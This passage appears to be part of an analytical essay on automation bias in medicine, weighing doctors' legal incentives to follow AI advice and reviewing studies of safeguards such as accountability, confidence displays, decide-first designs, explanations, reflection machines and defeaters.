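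A doctor's legal risk is the chance that her decision harms the patient multiplied by the chance that a court then holds her liable. In an example with invented numbers, a doctor thinks a tool's advice is wrong and believes that following it would harm 4 per cent of such patients, while overriding it would harm 3 per cent. If a court would hold her liable for 30 per cent of the harms when she followed the tool and 50 per cent when she overrode it, her risk is 1.2 per cent if she follows and 1.5 per cent if she overrides. Following the tool is legally safer for her, though she expects it to harm one more patient in every 100. Her legal interest would favour overriding the tool only if she thought that following it would harm more than 5 per cent of patients.

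Tobia and colleagues recognise this problem. They write that a doctor who is extremely confident that standard advice is wrong would still have some legal protection if she followed it, but that a high enough risk of harm should outweigh this protection. If the doctor in the example follows the tool for legal protection, she has not deferred to it, because her belief about the treatment has not changed. Researchers who recorded only her decision would wrongly conclude that she trusted the tool.

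In November 2026, Bettelheim reports, the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform. A liability shield would strengthen doctors' incentive to follow the software against their own judgement unless it also protected those who overrode it for good reasons. Bernstein's group has found that double-checking an AI's results may reduce a doctor's legal risk, which would give doctors who have the time a reason to look at the evidence instead of just agreeing with the machine.

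The radiologist in the pressured case has less legal reason to comply than the doctor with the chemotherapy patient. Her tool labelled a suspicious nodule benign. If she overrides it and the nodule is harmless, the patient has an unnecessary follow-up and little to sue for. If she accepts it and the nodule is cancer, she can say that the software missed it too, but in the brain-bleed case half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even though the AI had also missed the bleed. The share was 56 per cent when there was no AI, but with at most about 270 people in each condition, chance could easily explain the difference. She complied because of the hospital's paperwork, which would be a poor excuse in court for signing a report she did not believe.

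## Do safeguards improve judgement or only reduce acceptance?

A hospital that requires written reasons for every override discourages its radiologists from rejecting any advice, right or wrong. Most safeguards against automation bias discourage them from accepting advice instead, but can be just as indiscriminate.

The imagined reader who followed her tool in a random 800 of 1,000 disagreements got 620 scans right. Suppose a new warning makes her more suspicious, so that she follows it in only 600, again at random. She now accepts 180 wrong answers instead of 240, but she also rejects 280 right answers instead of 140, so the number of scans she gets right falls to 540. The warning has changed how often she follows the tool without helping her choose when to follow it, which is the failing that discrimination loss measures. To tell whether a safeguard works, we need to know how it affects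 the acceptance of right advice as well as wrong advice.

### Making people answerable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in 2000 with 181 participants, who had a highly reliable aid and instruments that were always right. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* reports that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance than when they were held accountable only for tracking a target, or not at all.

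Accountability was unlikely to do harm in this task, because participants who consulted the perfect instrument would find no reason to reject a correct directive. A doctor who looks again at a scan has no such instrument and may end up rejecting good advice. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, whom Jovchevski and colleagues cite for a sceptical view, found in 1989 that accountable people also gave more weight to irrelevant information.

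In Mosier and colleagues' simulator experiment with a false fire warning, making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except among those whom the researchers had made accountable. These errors presumably include rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice, which makes them a fairer measure than commission errors alone. But accountability may have removed the difference either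 by improving the performance of students with the less reliable aid or by worsening that of students with the more reliable one, so the result does not prove that accountability helped.

The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people are held accountable for. A radiologist who must justify only her overrides is accountable for disagreeing with the software rather than for being right. Her hospital could instead check her accuracy by comparing a random sample of her reports, including those in which she agreed with the software, with the patients' later diagnoses.

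### Showing when the tool is unsure

Users can't tell from a tool's overall accuracy which of its answers to doubt. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 flying instructors an aid for detecting and handling ice on a simulated aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those with the display had fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. A pilot can stall after following bad advice or after ignoring good advice, so the drop in stalls reflects better performance, not just lower acceptance of the aid's advice.

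Confidence figures may also have helped the online workers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), the study by Bansal's team that included law-school questions. In another task, people who classified beer reviews as positive or negative with the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone and 82 per cent for people alone. But every group that had the AI also saw its confidence, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the confidence figure. The researchers also had to correct the model's confidence scores, which matched its real accuracy poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable confidence estimates are harder to produce for language models than for older predictive systems.

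A tool can go further and withhold its low-confidence answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians, who treated fictionalised versions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers focused on a set of AI predictions, about 89 per cent of which were wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent when they saw these predictions.

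Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions. This restored only part of the lost accuracy, and these clinicians left conditions that needed treatment untreated significantly more often than clinicians did without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice. All of them had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative, but they may still have been reassured by the missing prediction, as a pharmacist may be when no alert appears. A real tool would probably do worse, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

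### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking users for an answer before they see the advice ensures that they have at least considered the case. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. One showed the advice after a 30-second wait, and the other showed it only when people clicked a button. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. The simulated AI chose the right ingredient in 75 per cent of cases.

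When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its advice and an explanation chose the same ingredient as the AI 64 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48 per cent. The paper does not give a separate score for questions where the advice was right, but it can be calculated from the other figures because a quarter of the questions came with wrong advice.

| Percentage of ingredients identified correctly | All questions | AI wrong | AI right (calculated) |
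|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 49 | 40 |
| Advice shown immediately | 56 | 8 | 72 |
| Forcing designs | 57 | 27 | 67 |
| Hypothetical: advice shown immediately, but ignored on a random quarter of questions | 53 | 18 | 64 |

The last row shows what would be expected if people had ignored the advice at random on a quarter of the questions. They would have followed wrong advice about as rarely as they did with the forcing designs, but they would have answered less accurately both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The forcing designs therefore seem to have improved people's judgement slightly, although their three-point advantage on right advice could easily be chance. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the designs gained 19 points on the quarter of questions with wrong advice and lost about five on the rest.

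Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their study doesn't favour deciding first over the other two. They also found that the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A hospital that let its doctors choose the version of a tool they liked best might therefore get one that protects patients less.

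Later clinical experiments by Rosbach and colleagues, Cabitza and colleagues, and Goh and colleagues had every participant answer before seeing the advice, so they cannot show what clinicians would have done if the advice had come first. Doctors in Cabitza's experiments usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, but how often they did so varied widely between groups that followed the same procedure. Radiologists reading knee scans switched to the AI's answer in 13 per cent of disagreements, while orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays switched in 44 per cent. This variation makes it harder to blame the doctors' reluctance to switch on having answered first.

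The re-arrest experiment that Guo's group reanalysed compared deciding before seeing the AI's advice with seeing the advice first. Deciding first improved how often people followed the AI, but not their choice of which cases to follow it on. Researchers should run the same comparison with clinicians before hospitals adopt the design as a safeguard, since entering a reading for every scan also takes time.

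### Explanations

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice if it is less convincing when the advice is wrong, but often it isn't. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* studied AI advice on beer reviews and law-school questions. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the law-school questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. In both tasks, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did worse when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. They tended to do better when it was right, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

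Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations of AI predictions on 457 clinicians. The patients had acute respiratory failure, as in the group's later experiment. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

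The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. Explanations may have helped slightly with both kinds of advice, but the improvement with the biased models could be chance, because the results are consistent with explanations removing more than half of the harm or making it a little worse.

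The explanations were heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap from a biased model that predicted pneumonia. It highlights bone, which reveals a patient's age, instead of the lungs, which was a visible and very good reason to distrust the prediction. Sarah Jabbour suggested that clinicians have to understand such an explanation before it can help them.

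Later work on heatmaps is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. These figures are averages over all the scans, so they would not show whether accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

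### Reflection machines

Jovchevski and colleagues think the remedy for strong automation bias should directly reduce excessive trust. One of the two tools they discuss is a reflection machine, which questions the user instead of giving answers. Pim Haselager and colleagues developed the idea for medicine in 2024. The machine might ask a radiologist why the software labelled a nodule benign, what else the nodule could be, or whether the patient is unusual in any way.

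Clinicians may defer to the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that it gives no verdict to defer to, and that developers can now keep language models within a narrow conversational role. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a question can suggest an answer. For example, a radiologist might start to see an old scar after the machine asks about one.

Reflection also takes time. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the machines are unsuitable when people have only seconds to decide, and would use them at stages where there is time to think. They also acknowledge that clinicians may answer the questions mechanically, as people often do with checklists, and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the clinician has written. This might work for a while, but a radiologist with 50 scans to read has a strong incentive to learn which answers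 end the conversation fastest. Jovchevski and colleagues also warn that users and language models may adapt to each other over time until the questioning becomes superficial.

They cite research suggesting that reflective prompts can strengthen critical thinking, but they do not report a trial of whether these prompts help clinicians reject more wrong advice while still accepting right advice. Buçinca's tests of forcing designs are a rough substitute for such a trial, since those designs also make people think without giving them new facts, and their benefit was small. A machine that shows "what else could it be?" with every label casts the same doubt on correct labels as on incorrect ones. It can improve judgement only if the clinician knows enough to tell which labels to reject.

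### Defeaters

The other tool, which Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman proposed in 2025, builds defeaters into the software's display. If the software diagnoses a condition from a scan, an undercutting defeater might warn that the scan is blurred, while a rebutting defeater might show blood results that are more typical of another condition.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters better suited to countering automation bias because they draw attention to the contrary evidence. This is a good argument for using them against weak automation bias, where the person has not consulted that evidence, but it is less convincing for strong automation bias, where the person already knows about it. A radiologist who has seen a spiky margin and discounted it learns nothing new from an alert about it, though she may take it more seriously if the alert comes from a tool she trusts.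 She might learn more from an undercutting warning that the tool often misjudges nodules like this one.

Too many defeaters could overload clinicians. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that users might end up doing all the work the software was supposed to save, or might dismiss the warnings as a formality. They leave it to future research in each field to determine the right number of defeaters.

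The right number depends on how well the warnings pick out errors. Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 scans, and a warning appears on eight of its ten errors and nine of its correct answers. A radiologist who looks carefully at these 17 scans will find most of the errors in about a sixth of the time it would take to recheck all 100. If she instead rejects the tool's answer whenever a warning appears, she will correct eight errors but introduce nine.

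*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* comes close to testing rebutting defeaters. When the AI's confidence was low, one version of the display also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the AI less often, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence examples. If people had become equally suspicious of its right and wrong answers, they would have rejected 18 right answers for every seven wrong ones they corrected. To improve accuracy, the opposing evidence had to reduce agreement with wrong answers more than two and a half times as much as agreement with right ones.

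The biased models' heatmaps in effect gave clinicians a reason to discount a prediction without showing that it was false, but clinicians had to interpret the heatmaps for themselves. A plain sentence saying that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked better, but a developer who knew that would presumably have fixed the model.

### From remedies to causes

People's errors probably came from inattention if a remedy works by prompting them to check, and from trusting the tool too much if it works by showing them the tool's limits. On this reasoning, the accountability experiment in 2000 points to inattention. Participants who were answerable for accuracy had a reason to watch the instruments but learned nothing new about the aid from being answerable, whereas those answerable for tracking had a reason to watch the target. McGuirl and Sarter's results point towards overtrust,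 because pilots who saw the aid's confidence also judged its accuracy better.

But the same remedy can both lower trust and direct attention. A low confidence figure gives a pilot reason to discount the advice and to check the instruments at that moment. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to record what people looked at and ask how accurate they thought the tool was. If a confidence display helped only those who then examined more evidence, it worked mainly by directing their attention. If people rejected doubtful advice without looking further, it changed their trust.

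In Rosbach's decide-first experiment, the pathologists all judged each image alone first, yet they later abandoned correct judgements 38 times. Some may not have looked at the image properly the second time, but they had all examined it once, so a safeguard that only makes people look once will not prevent such errors.

Withholding the software's label until the radiologist has entered a reading would help the one who signed her report without opening the scan, because she would have to look at it. The confident radiologist has already looked, and needs a record of how often the tool is right when it contradicts radiologists who are as sure as she is. The same kind of record could reassure the doubtful radiologist that she was right to follow the tool.

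None of these measures would help the pressured radiologist much, because she saw the evidence and did not trust the tool. If a reflection machine prompted her with questions only when she disagreed with the software, she would have one more reason to agree. Her hospital could stop asking her to justify overrides in writing, or ask for a justification just as often when she accepts the label.
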